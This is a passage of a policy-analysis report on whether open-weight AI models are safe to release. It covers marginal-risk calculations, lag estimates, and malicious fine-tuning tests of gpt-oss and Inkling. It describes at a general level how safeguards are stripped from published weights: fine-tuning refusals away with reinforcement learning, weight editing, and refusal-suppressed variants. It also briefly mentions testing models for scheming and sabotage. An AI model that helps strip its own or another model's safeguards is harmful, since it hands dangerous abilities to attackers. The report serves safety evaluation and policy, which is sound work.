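The shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide. It was also best far more often when there was more opportunistic misuse. With misuse in the top quarter of its range, controlled access was best in 38.2% of combinations, compared with only 2.5% when misuse was in the bottom quarter. The best early-access period in the baseline was 1.72 years, but this was close to the two-year maximum allowed, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

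Commey uses illustrative inputs, including a cost of irreversibility of 0.38 for weights published with safeguards and 0.52 for weights published with minimal restrictions. A reader who thinks a permanent release could contribute to a catastrophe would choose much larger values and might well reach the opposite conclusion.

The assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently is also doubtful. If a rival publishes a comparable model, both groups can download it that day. Commey acknowledges that the paper's model excludes such shared events. If rival releases are the main source of substitutes, withholding a model may delay both groups by similar amounts, and any advantage for adversaries would have to come from theft, privileged access or greater skill in using what they download.

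The model also has no variable for how long a safeguard lasts. It holds constant the share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards deter, although that share would probably fall as altered copies spread and became easier to use. A safeguard that sophisticated adversaries could not remove would also reduce what they gain from publication and strengthen the case for publishing. The model is therefore little help in estimating how much durability is worth, though its comparison of delays is useful.

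### Does the danger fade?

Published weights remain available indefinitely, but they may become less dangerous over time because attackers may lose interest in a model once newer ones perform much better. A safeguard is more likely to hold if it is needed for less time. In the earlier calculation, it has a 70% chance of lasting one year and a 34% chance of lasting three.

This reply assumes that a model's danger depends on how it compares with newer technology. That is plausible for much of computer security, where defenders repair the flaws an old model can find, but less so for biology, because a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous microbe will still be able to do so after better models appear. And if attackers drop an old model because a newer open-weight model is more helpful, the danger has grown.

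Society can also adapt, both during a delay and after a release. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling vaccines and keeping offline backups, but find little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against threats involving AI. Adaptation also depends on somebody paying for these measures and finishing them in time. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes reports of software flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly repairs follow. A delay of a few months could be enough to repair a widely used program, but probably not to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

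Websites hosting a model can remove it. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, although determined people can still find copies that others have saved or uploaded elsewhere. Removal works best before many people have downloaded the model. For example, removing GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face after its first few weeks would have left many copies in circulation.

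## How much risk does one more open model add?

Anyone who wants a model without refusals can already choose from thousands, so one more may give an attacker nothing new, or it may give them an ability that no existing model offers. The marginal (additional) risk of a release therefore depends on what existing models and other tools already make possible, and it can be very large. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both applied this reasoning when they compared their open-weight models with existing ones before publishing the weights.

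### Six steps for one kind of misuse

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to assess marginal risk. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including how someone would carry it out, who they would be and what resources they would have.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how far people can already do this without open models.
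3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Gather evidence of marginal risk by asking whether open models make anything possible that existing tools don't, or that existing defences wouldn't stop.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk, since they can improve old defences and build new ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried this on two kinds of misuse. One was making fake sexual images of real people. The people who did this, usually individuals or online groups, already had Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 such images. Social media platforms could take down images they knew about. Open image models still added risk, because one person could fine-tune a model to depict a particular victim and share it with people who had no technical skill.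 Defence looked hard, since many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. The team concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

The other was automated searching for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same tools, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption, made in February 2024, looks weaker now. According to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its own research on the subject, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers did this, not criminals, but a new assessment would have to take it into account.

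The team also checked seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues, for example, described clearly how untrained people might obtain pandemic pathogens with a model's help. But it did not examine how they might do so without AI, compare the model's answers with information on the internet, or consider that people can jailbreak closed models too. Musser's study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger.

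Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but it cannot show on its own that open models increase that danger. They think researchers disagreed so sharply partly because different studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

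A completed assessment doesn't settle whether to release a model. The six steps include no way to weigh the risks of release against its benefits or against the downsides of withholding the model, and they cover only kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

### Comparing models with their safeguards off

For a particular attacker and a particular harmful task, the fourth step comes down to a subtraction:

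added risk = P(new) − P(best alternative)

P(new) is the attacker's chance of success with the new model after removing whatever safeguards they can. P(best alternative) is their chance if the developer does not publish, and it is the highest of three values:

- P(open), the chance with the best existing open-weight model, also with its safeguards removed
- P(closed), the chance with a closed model, as far as this attacker could misuse it
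- P(other), the chance with ordinary sources such as search engines, textbooks and standard software

If the new model is worse than the best alternative, it adds no risk, because an attacker has no reason to use it. If the attacker can combine several sources, assessing the added risk means comparing everything available before the release with everything available after it.

Removable safeguards make it easy to get this subtraction wrong. Suppose an altered copy of the new model would give an attacker a 20% chance of success, but the developer tests the model with its refusals in place and measures 1%. Altered copies of existing models already give 4.5%. The developer would conclude that the release adds no risk, when it adds 15.5 percentage points. Comparing an altered new model with older models that still refuse would instead overstate the added risk.

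Estimates of P(closed) need similar care. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because users can sometimes get around its safeguards through jailbreaks or a fine-tuning service. But counting a closed model's full ability can overstate the risk, since a model available only to vetted users, such as Claude Mythos Preview, does little to raise P(closed) for most criminals.

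Suppose an altered copy of the new model gives a 5% chance of success, and the best existing altered model gives 4.5%. The release adds half a percentage point, or one extra success per 200 attempts on average. Whether this is acceptable depends on the task, since one more successful scam does much less harm than one more successful release of a pathogen. It also depends on whether the number of attempts stays the same. If the new model is easier to use and attempts rise from 200 to 400, the expected number of successes rises from 9 to 20, mostly because of the extra attempts.

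A difference of half a percentage point is also very hard to measure. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a tester would need about 28,000 attempts with each model to distinguish 5% from 4.5%. Automated tests might run that many attempts for some tasks, but a trial with human volunteers could not. A test can therefore find "no significant difference" even if the risk has increased by this much.

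The same subtraction gives an upper limit on what tamper resistance can achieve. A perfectly durable safeguard can prevent only the risk that the release would otherwise add:

| Situation | Best alternative | New model, safeguards removed | Most that a durable safeguard can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally capable unprotected model is already public | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 points |
| The new model is slightly ahead | 4.5% | 5% | 0.5 points |
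| The new model is far ahead | 4.5% | 20% | 15.5 points |

In the last case, an imperfect safeguard can prevent as much harm as a perfect one. Attackers could get a 4.5% chance elsewhere, so reducing their chance with the new model below 4.5% prevents no further harm. A weaker safeguard that limits their chance to 10% would still prevent 10 of the 15.5 percentage points.

Calculating the risk of a single release misses the benefit of developers acting together. Suppose five developers are about to publish equally capable models. If only one makes its safeguards durable, the effort achieves nothing because attackers can use the other four models, but if all five do, attackers lose the capability. A developer that considers only its own release could therefore reasonably decide not to make its safeguards durable.

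### When small increases add up

Suppose each of the next ten leading open-weight models raises the attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point. Together they more than double it, from 4.5% to 9.5%. A developer that accepts any increase below one point would approve all ten releases. It would reject a single model that raised the chance from 4.5% to 9.5%, but its rule would allow that same model if the developer first published nine weaker versions.

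Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that risk can grow substantially even if each release looks acceptable. The 2025 edition calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice slowly heating water. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes OpenAI's decision to publish its gpt-oss models for relying on a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Each such release becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

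The estimate of added risk therefore depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023 without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. If an attacker with only the older technology had a 2% chance, the model that gives a 5% chance adds 3 percentage points against the pre-AI baseline and 0.5 against the post-AI one. The first figure measures how much AI as a whole has raised the risk, and the second measures how much this release would change it. The paper found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used, and it recommends that they do. Zhang adds that comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish.

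One remedy is to measure every release from the same starting point. If developers agreed that public models may raise the chance by no more than 2 percentage points above the original 4.5%, the first four of the ten releases would pass and the fifth, at 7%, would not. Another remedy is an absolute ceiling, which at 8% would allow seven releases. People can set a ceiling according to how much harm they are willing to tolerate, whereas a fixed baseline accepts the starting risk even if it was already too high.

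Either limit works well only if everyone keeps to it. Suppose one developer breaks the 8% ceiling by publishing a model that gives attackers a 9% chance, and a second developer has a model at 8.5%. Blocking the second model would deprive legitimate users of some benefit and prevent hardly any misuse, but allowing it would mean that the ceiling stops applying once anyone breaks it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how one company's defection could lead many others to lower their protections at the same time. A sensible compromise would be to apply the ceiling strictly to any model that would be the first to cross it, and to judge later models by how much risk they add. Better defences, such as more companies screening orders for synthetic DNA, could also bring the risk back below the ceiling.

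Some people reject marginal-risk reasoning on moral grounds. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless with dangerous viruses that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The laboratory then learns that another is equally careless, which doesn't excuse its own carelessness.

The example is right that the laboratory is unacceptable, but a correct marginal calculation leads to the same conclusion. Two independent laboratories have a combined monthly chance of 1.99%, so the second adds almost a full percentage point. Open-weight models differ because one can substitute for another. An attacker who already has an altered model gains little from a second, identical one. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the harm. According to GovAI's paper, accidents, such as a model giving bad health advice, probably increase with the number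 of users. For such harms, a careless competitor's model does little to reduce the risk that one's own model adds.

### How far open models trail closed ones

P(open) and P(closed) change with every major release, so an assessor needs current measurements. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in computer security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test used for the estimate.

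The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, that range from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February. The longer figure comes from simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months old and had not been at the frontier.

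Safeguards barely affected these results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what the models could do with their safeguards removed, though AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get their best possible performance.

Other estimates for computer security are similar. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months, using 291 tasks. In the same study, the length of task that leading models could handle had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could presumably handle tasks about half as long as closed models.

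Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026, as measured by its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test favors open models, since one can count as caught up even if it is probably still slightly worse. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

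Even six months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers train harder for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it, though, because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models less well than their developers do.

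Tse and colleagues would decide how closely to examine a model by comparing it with the closed frontier. Models ahead of the frontier would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, and those well below it would get simplified evaluations. This is practical, but it can miss a large marginal risk. If closed companies guard their best models well, an open-weight model could be well below the frontier and still give most attackers far more capability than they had before.

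The value of a durable safeguard depends more on how far a model leads other open-weight models than on how far it lags behind closed ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests and helped with exploits and attacks without objection. A durable safeguard on GLM-5.2 would therefore have kept comparable hacking ability from attackers for two months at most. A safeguard on GLM-5.3 would have been worth more, because that model outperformed both in Anthropic's tests.

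These lags do not measure harm, because four months of progress might make no difference to an attacker or might turn a failed attack into a successful one. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders responding to the attack, and the institute says that its results support no conclusions about abilities outside computer security. An assessor would need separate evidence about biological weapons.

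The lags also don't reflect price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An open-weight model that only matches an older closed one could still lead to more attacks if each attempt costs much less.

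## How do developers test for the removal of safeguards?

To compare a new model with existing ones, a developer needs to estimate what the new model can do once its safeguards are gone. One way to do this before release is a malicious fine-tuning test. The developer trains a private copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, measures what the copy can do, and uses the result to decide whether to publish the weights.

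The developer assumes that the safeguards will fail and asks whether the model would be acceptable without them, rather than how long they will last.

Developers need to test an altered copy of the model, because tests of the released version don't show what it can do once its safeguards are removed. In 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored about 0% because it refused every question, a result that could be mistaken for ignorance. A copy trained further to comply and to do better at biology scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that testers cannot fully assess an open-weight model by varying its prompts, and should also try altering the model.

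### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. The team tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two versions, in biology and computer security. They left out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, also covers, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

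The framework sets a "High" threshold for each area. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats.

The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be more capable in biology and computer security. For biology, the model practised answering specialist questions and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, with access to a web browser. For computer security, it practised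 on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking a program or a code to find hidden text.

The team compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

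| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that rarely appears in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
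| TroubleshootingBench | Failed experiments, from protocols not available online | Lower | Clearly higher |

The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. These tests did not include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio had finished.

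The extra training barely improved performance in computer security. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints from the testers. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and mishandling tools. The team also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and having it choose the best of several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points.

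The study also includes a small check on data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts, so halving some of the data seems to have made little difference. This is weak evidence about filtering in general, because the filtering in Deep Ignorance removed far more of the relevant material.

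### From the results to the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results to assess whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even with the company's own training methods. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. They also thank outsiders for feedback, including METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, but OpenAI decided whether the model had passed.

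OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below the High threshold depends heavily on its earlier judgment that o3 was below it. Since gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3, it should be below the threshold too. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, it was probably wrong about gpt-oss. The margin below the threshold is also unclear, because OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss.

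A score near o3's is good evidence about an open-weight model's ability, but it doesn't show that attackers could already get the same help from o3. OpenAI controls access to o3, so few attackers could get as much from it as the team got from a version without refusals.

The comparison with open models is also incomplete. OpenAI reported that other open-weight models scored at or near gpt-oss before its malicious fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, but this probably overstates its lead because the team had not fine-tuned its competitors. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. They conclude that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, which seems a fair reading of results that err in both directions.

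### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

A year later Thinking Machines applied similar reasoning to Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines mainly compared them with existing open-weight models, whereas OpenAI had also used an absolute threshold.

The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and computer security, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. It reports that both models did about as well as other open-weight models in all three. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

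- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in computer security and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

The company then ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do, and concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had measured added risk only by benchmark scores and listed this as a weakness of their study.

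Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants" that the company used to estimate what Inkling could do without safeguards. The card doesn't include these variants' scores or the amount of computing power or specialist data used to make them. Its safety scores are for the model with refusals in place. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, and 78.0% on FORTRESS, which uses prompts written to get around refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0% on FORTRESS, but that difference is irrelevant if an attacker removes the refusals from both models.

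Inkling's general abilities make the conclusion plausible for computer security. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, scored 82.7%. An attacker who wanted a hacking tool would probably have chosen GLM-5.2. The card has no comparable evidence for biology.

Inkling-Small shows why the company was right to consider ease of use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, compared with 77.6% for Inkling. The compressed version of Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end processor can provide, while the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600.

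Thinking Machines also plans to release future models in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too risky to publish today might become acceptable once defences have improved. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 5 November 2026) offered the company's next model through its own fine-tuning service, with the weights closed. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing had finished. A week gives testers a chance to stop the release if they find something serious, but it gives defenders very little time to prepare and customers little time to test the safeguards through fine-tuning.

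Few comparable tests of other open-weight models from 2026 are public. Meta, Google and Mistral do not appear to have published malicious fine-tuning results for Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 or Mistral Large 4, though they may have run such tests privately. Google says it evaluates its open models rigorously, but it is unclear from that statement whether its testers remove the models' refusals first.

### How much a pass proves

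A developer would like to publish a model only if no attack within a given budget could change its weights so that it scores above a set threshold on dangerous tasks. A single attack that raises the score above the threshold shows that the model has failed. But nobody can try every attack, so the model may still be unsafe even if its score stayed below the threshold in every test.

Suppose the threshold is 60 and the developer's best attempt reaches 52, so the model passes. If an attacker later finds a method that adds ten points, the same weights would reach 62. The developer could allow for this by requiring a score well below the threshold, but it would have to guess how far below.

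The gpt-oss results suggest that only a small margin was needed for the methods available in 2025. OpenAI used its best training techniques, and its additional attempts in computer security gained almost nothing. However, Wallace and colleagues list several things that a determined attacker might do better. Their training dataset was small and had no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools. They also did not use further pretraining to restore the biological material that had been filtered out, which they think might have added more knowledge than reinforcement learning could.

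A smaller developer that runs the same kind of test with less money or weaker training methods may fall much further short of what attackers could do, and could pass a model that OpenAI's team would have failed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* describes the relation between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk as still "poorly understood", even after the gpt-oss study. Publishing the results of several attacks, each with a larger budget than the last, would help. A pass is more convincing if scores level off as spending rises than if they are still climbing at the largest budget.

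Results also go out of date. Gpt-oss failed many hacking tasks because it managed time and tools badly, weaknesses that ordinary developers also want to fix. Someone who improves the model for office work could make it a better hacker without intending to. Attackers can also train it on examples written by newer, more capable models. When OpenAI tried this in 2025, the best model it used to write examples was a precursor of o3. Repeating the test now would help defenders and show how large a safety margin to leave for the next model.

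Outsiders can repeat the test once the weights are public. OpenAI did not release its maliciously fine-tuned copies, but a well-funded laboratory could make its own and compare the scores. Before release, outsiders must rely on the developer, which has an interest in passing, and on the testers it invited.

### Which attacker?

A test's result depends on the attacker the developer has in mind, and many developers are vague about this. Zhang looked at the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Magic, an AI company, described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Other policies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Major developers of open-weight models,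 such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no description of the attackers they worry about.

Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table shows these alongside the attacker that Wallace and colleagues assumed for gpt-oss.

| Attribute | Lowest and highest tier | Attacker assumed for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts; makes breakthroughs in the field | Can retrain a model's weights |
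| Prior domain knowledge | None; intuitive mastery | Enough to collect specialist data |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster; an institution of 100 or more | No description |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; large permanent facilities | Strong computing; no description of laboratories |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Seven figures for computing |
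| Time horizon | Under a day; over six months | No description |

Listing attackers' attributes separately makes the gaps easier to see. An attacker who can retrain a model but has no laboratory might get excellent advice and be unable to use it, while a group with a laboratory and trained biologists might need help with only one difficult step. OpenAI's threshold for biology concerns novices, so a model could pass the test and still save an expert group months of work.

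Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing. An attacker with a few thousand dollars could probably do both, or download a copy that somebody else had altered. The seven-figure budget therefore shows how hard OpenAI tried, but it is a poor guide to the cost of getting most of the same ability.

An attacker's patience makes a larger difference in computer security. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts. Someone trying to break into a live network unnoticed probably could not, because each failed attempt might alert the defenders. Zhang asks whether testers should count a success within five attempts or within a hundred, and the choice depends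 on the attacker's time and money. A developer that assumes attackers will give up after a few attempts could pass a model that would fail if the test allowed more.

Different assumptions can also make results impossible to compare. If one company tests against a hobbyist with a free weekend and another against a funded team with six months, both might report "no material added risk" and mean different things. Zhang's scheme would reveal the difference in assumptions, but it leaves open which attackers a developer should worry about and how much risk is acceptable.

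### When a model fails

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both concluded that their models could be published, so neither had to show what it would do with a model that was too dangerous without safeguards. The simplest option would be to keep the weights closed. The developer could also remove the dangerous ability, then test the model's tamper resistance by repeating the malicious fine-tuning to see whether the ability comes back.

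Developers will probably face this choice more often as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. They suggest that continued safe releases will need stronger defences in society and new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model towards certain tasks. Thinking Machines is offering researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on such problems, including safeguards that survive malicious fine-tuning.

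A developer whose model fails a safeguard test has a strong incentive to reconsider the test. It could decide that a seven-figure budget was unrealistic, that 367 attempts were too many, or that a newly released competitor had changed the baseline. Any of these might be true, but they are less convincing after a bad result. Zhang recommends describing the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see their data. If the developer also published its threshold in advance, it would be harder to change a fail to a pass.

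## What do developers say about removal after release?

No major developer of open-weight models appears to have published a rule requiring it to show that safeguards survive tampering before it releases weights. Meta comes closest, with a policy that implies such a rule for its most dangerous models. Several other developers publish weights while acknowledging that users can remove the safeguards.

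### Meta's policy on dangerous models

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta published the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which sets out how it decides whether to release its most capable models. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

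Meta first tests a version of the model without safeguards and rates its risk. A model rated "moderate or lower" could not contribute substantially to any of the catastrophes Meta has described, and Meta can release it. A model rated "high" could contribute substantially if released. A "critical" rating means even continued development could be dangerous, or the model would be essential to a catastrophe and Meta could not contain the risk in the planned form of release. Meta may release a high or critical model only after adding safeguards and confirming that they reduce the risk to the moderate level.

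Meta requires safeguards to withstand attacks that are realistic for the planned form of release, which for open weights includes tampering by attackers who can train the model further. Before publishing weights, Meta also commits to training the model in dangerous subjects itself to estimate the most it could do, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Suppose Meta rates a model as high risk in biology, and trained refusals lower the hosted version's rating to moderate. Retraining would remove those refusals, so on a plain reading, the framework would require Meta to find a safeguard that survives retraining or keep the weights closed.

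Meta never states this conclusion, and it does not say how much training, money or skill a safeguard must withstand. Its only figures for biology are illustrative. On the BioTIER test, which includes questions that could support the development of biological weapons, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta does not say whether these attacks include fine-tuning. If they do, ordinary refusals would probably fail, as GLM-5.3's did when Anthropic's researchers edited its weights. Otherwise, a model could meet both figures and still lose its refusals within a day of release.

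The second version also changed the prescribed measure for a high rating from "Do not release" in 2025 to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta also made the rating easier to reach, because a model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, where it previously had to "uniquely enable" one. More models should therefore count as high, but Meta can release them if it is satisfied with the safeguards. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes that decision.

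Meta applies the same standards to open, API and closed releases. This is hard because some measures in its framework, such as monitoring for malicious use, work only for hosted models. An Anthropic employee made a similar point in a forum discussion of Anthropic's safety policy. For models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), one of the policy's lower risk tiers, Anthropic had committed to enforcing its acceptable-use rules, and to filtering data and testing for harmlessness whenever someone fine-tuned the model. The employee wrote that meeting these commitments with widely available weights was "presently beyond the state of the art", and that it would be "pretty cool" if somebody managed it. Another participant worried that open-weight developers would copy the policy without noticing that publishing weights violates its commitments.

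The employee's remark was informal and not a company position. It also covers more than tamper resistance. Even if nobody could remove a model's refusals, that would not let the developer find out who was breaking its rules on a private computer.

### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark

Meta has not yet faced a hard case. On 10 August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4 sixteen months earlier. According to Meta's model card, as reproduced by the Hugging Face user arpecious in *Optime-30B*, Glimmer is generally less capable than Meta's closed model Muse Spark, so it does not count as "Frontier AI" and the framework's conditions did not apply to it. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

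Meta compared Glimmer with other open-weight models on six chemistry and biology benchmarks. Glimmer did about as well as two models of similar size, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. It did worse than the much larger Kimi K3 on all six, although the scores on one test of laboratory protocols were close (80.2% for Glimmer and 81.9% for Kimi K3). Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to make new threats possible. Thinking Machines used the same kind of marginal-risk reasoning for Inkling, and it does not depend on the model's refusals lasting. Glimmer's card describes how Meta trained the model to behave safely and advises developers to add their own guardrails, but it does not mention that users can remove the training's effects.

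Releasing Muse Spark 1.2 is a more difficult decision. Fortune (2026) describes it as Meta's most advanced model on the market and reports that the company plans to open its weights. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) put the release of a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks". Meta had rated an earlier version, Muse Spark 1.0, moderate or lower for cyberattacks and loss of control, and it inferred Glimmer's ratings in those areas from Spark's. It did not infer Glimmer's chemistry and biology rating the same way, which may mean that Spark's rating there was higher or depended on safeguards. If so, publishing Spark's weights would force Meta to show how it interprets its rule about attackers who retrain a model. Meta's framework commits it to updating its published risk report when a model moves from closed to open release, so outsiders should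 be able to see what Meta tested.

### What other developers acknowledge

Google acknowledged in its 2024 technical report on the first Gemma models that it could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning them for malicious purposes, even though the terms of use prohibited this. It acknowledged the problem again in May 2026, in its comment to the Financial Times on abliteration. DeepSeek warned in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections.

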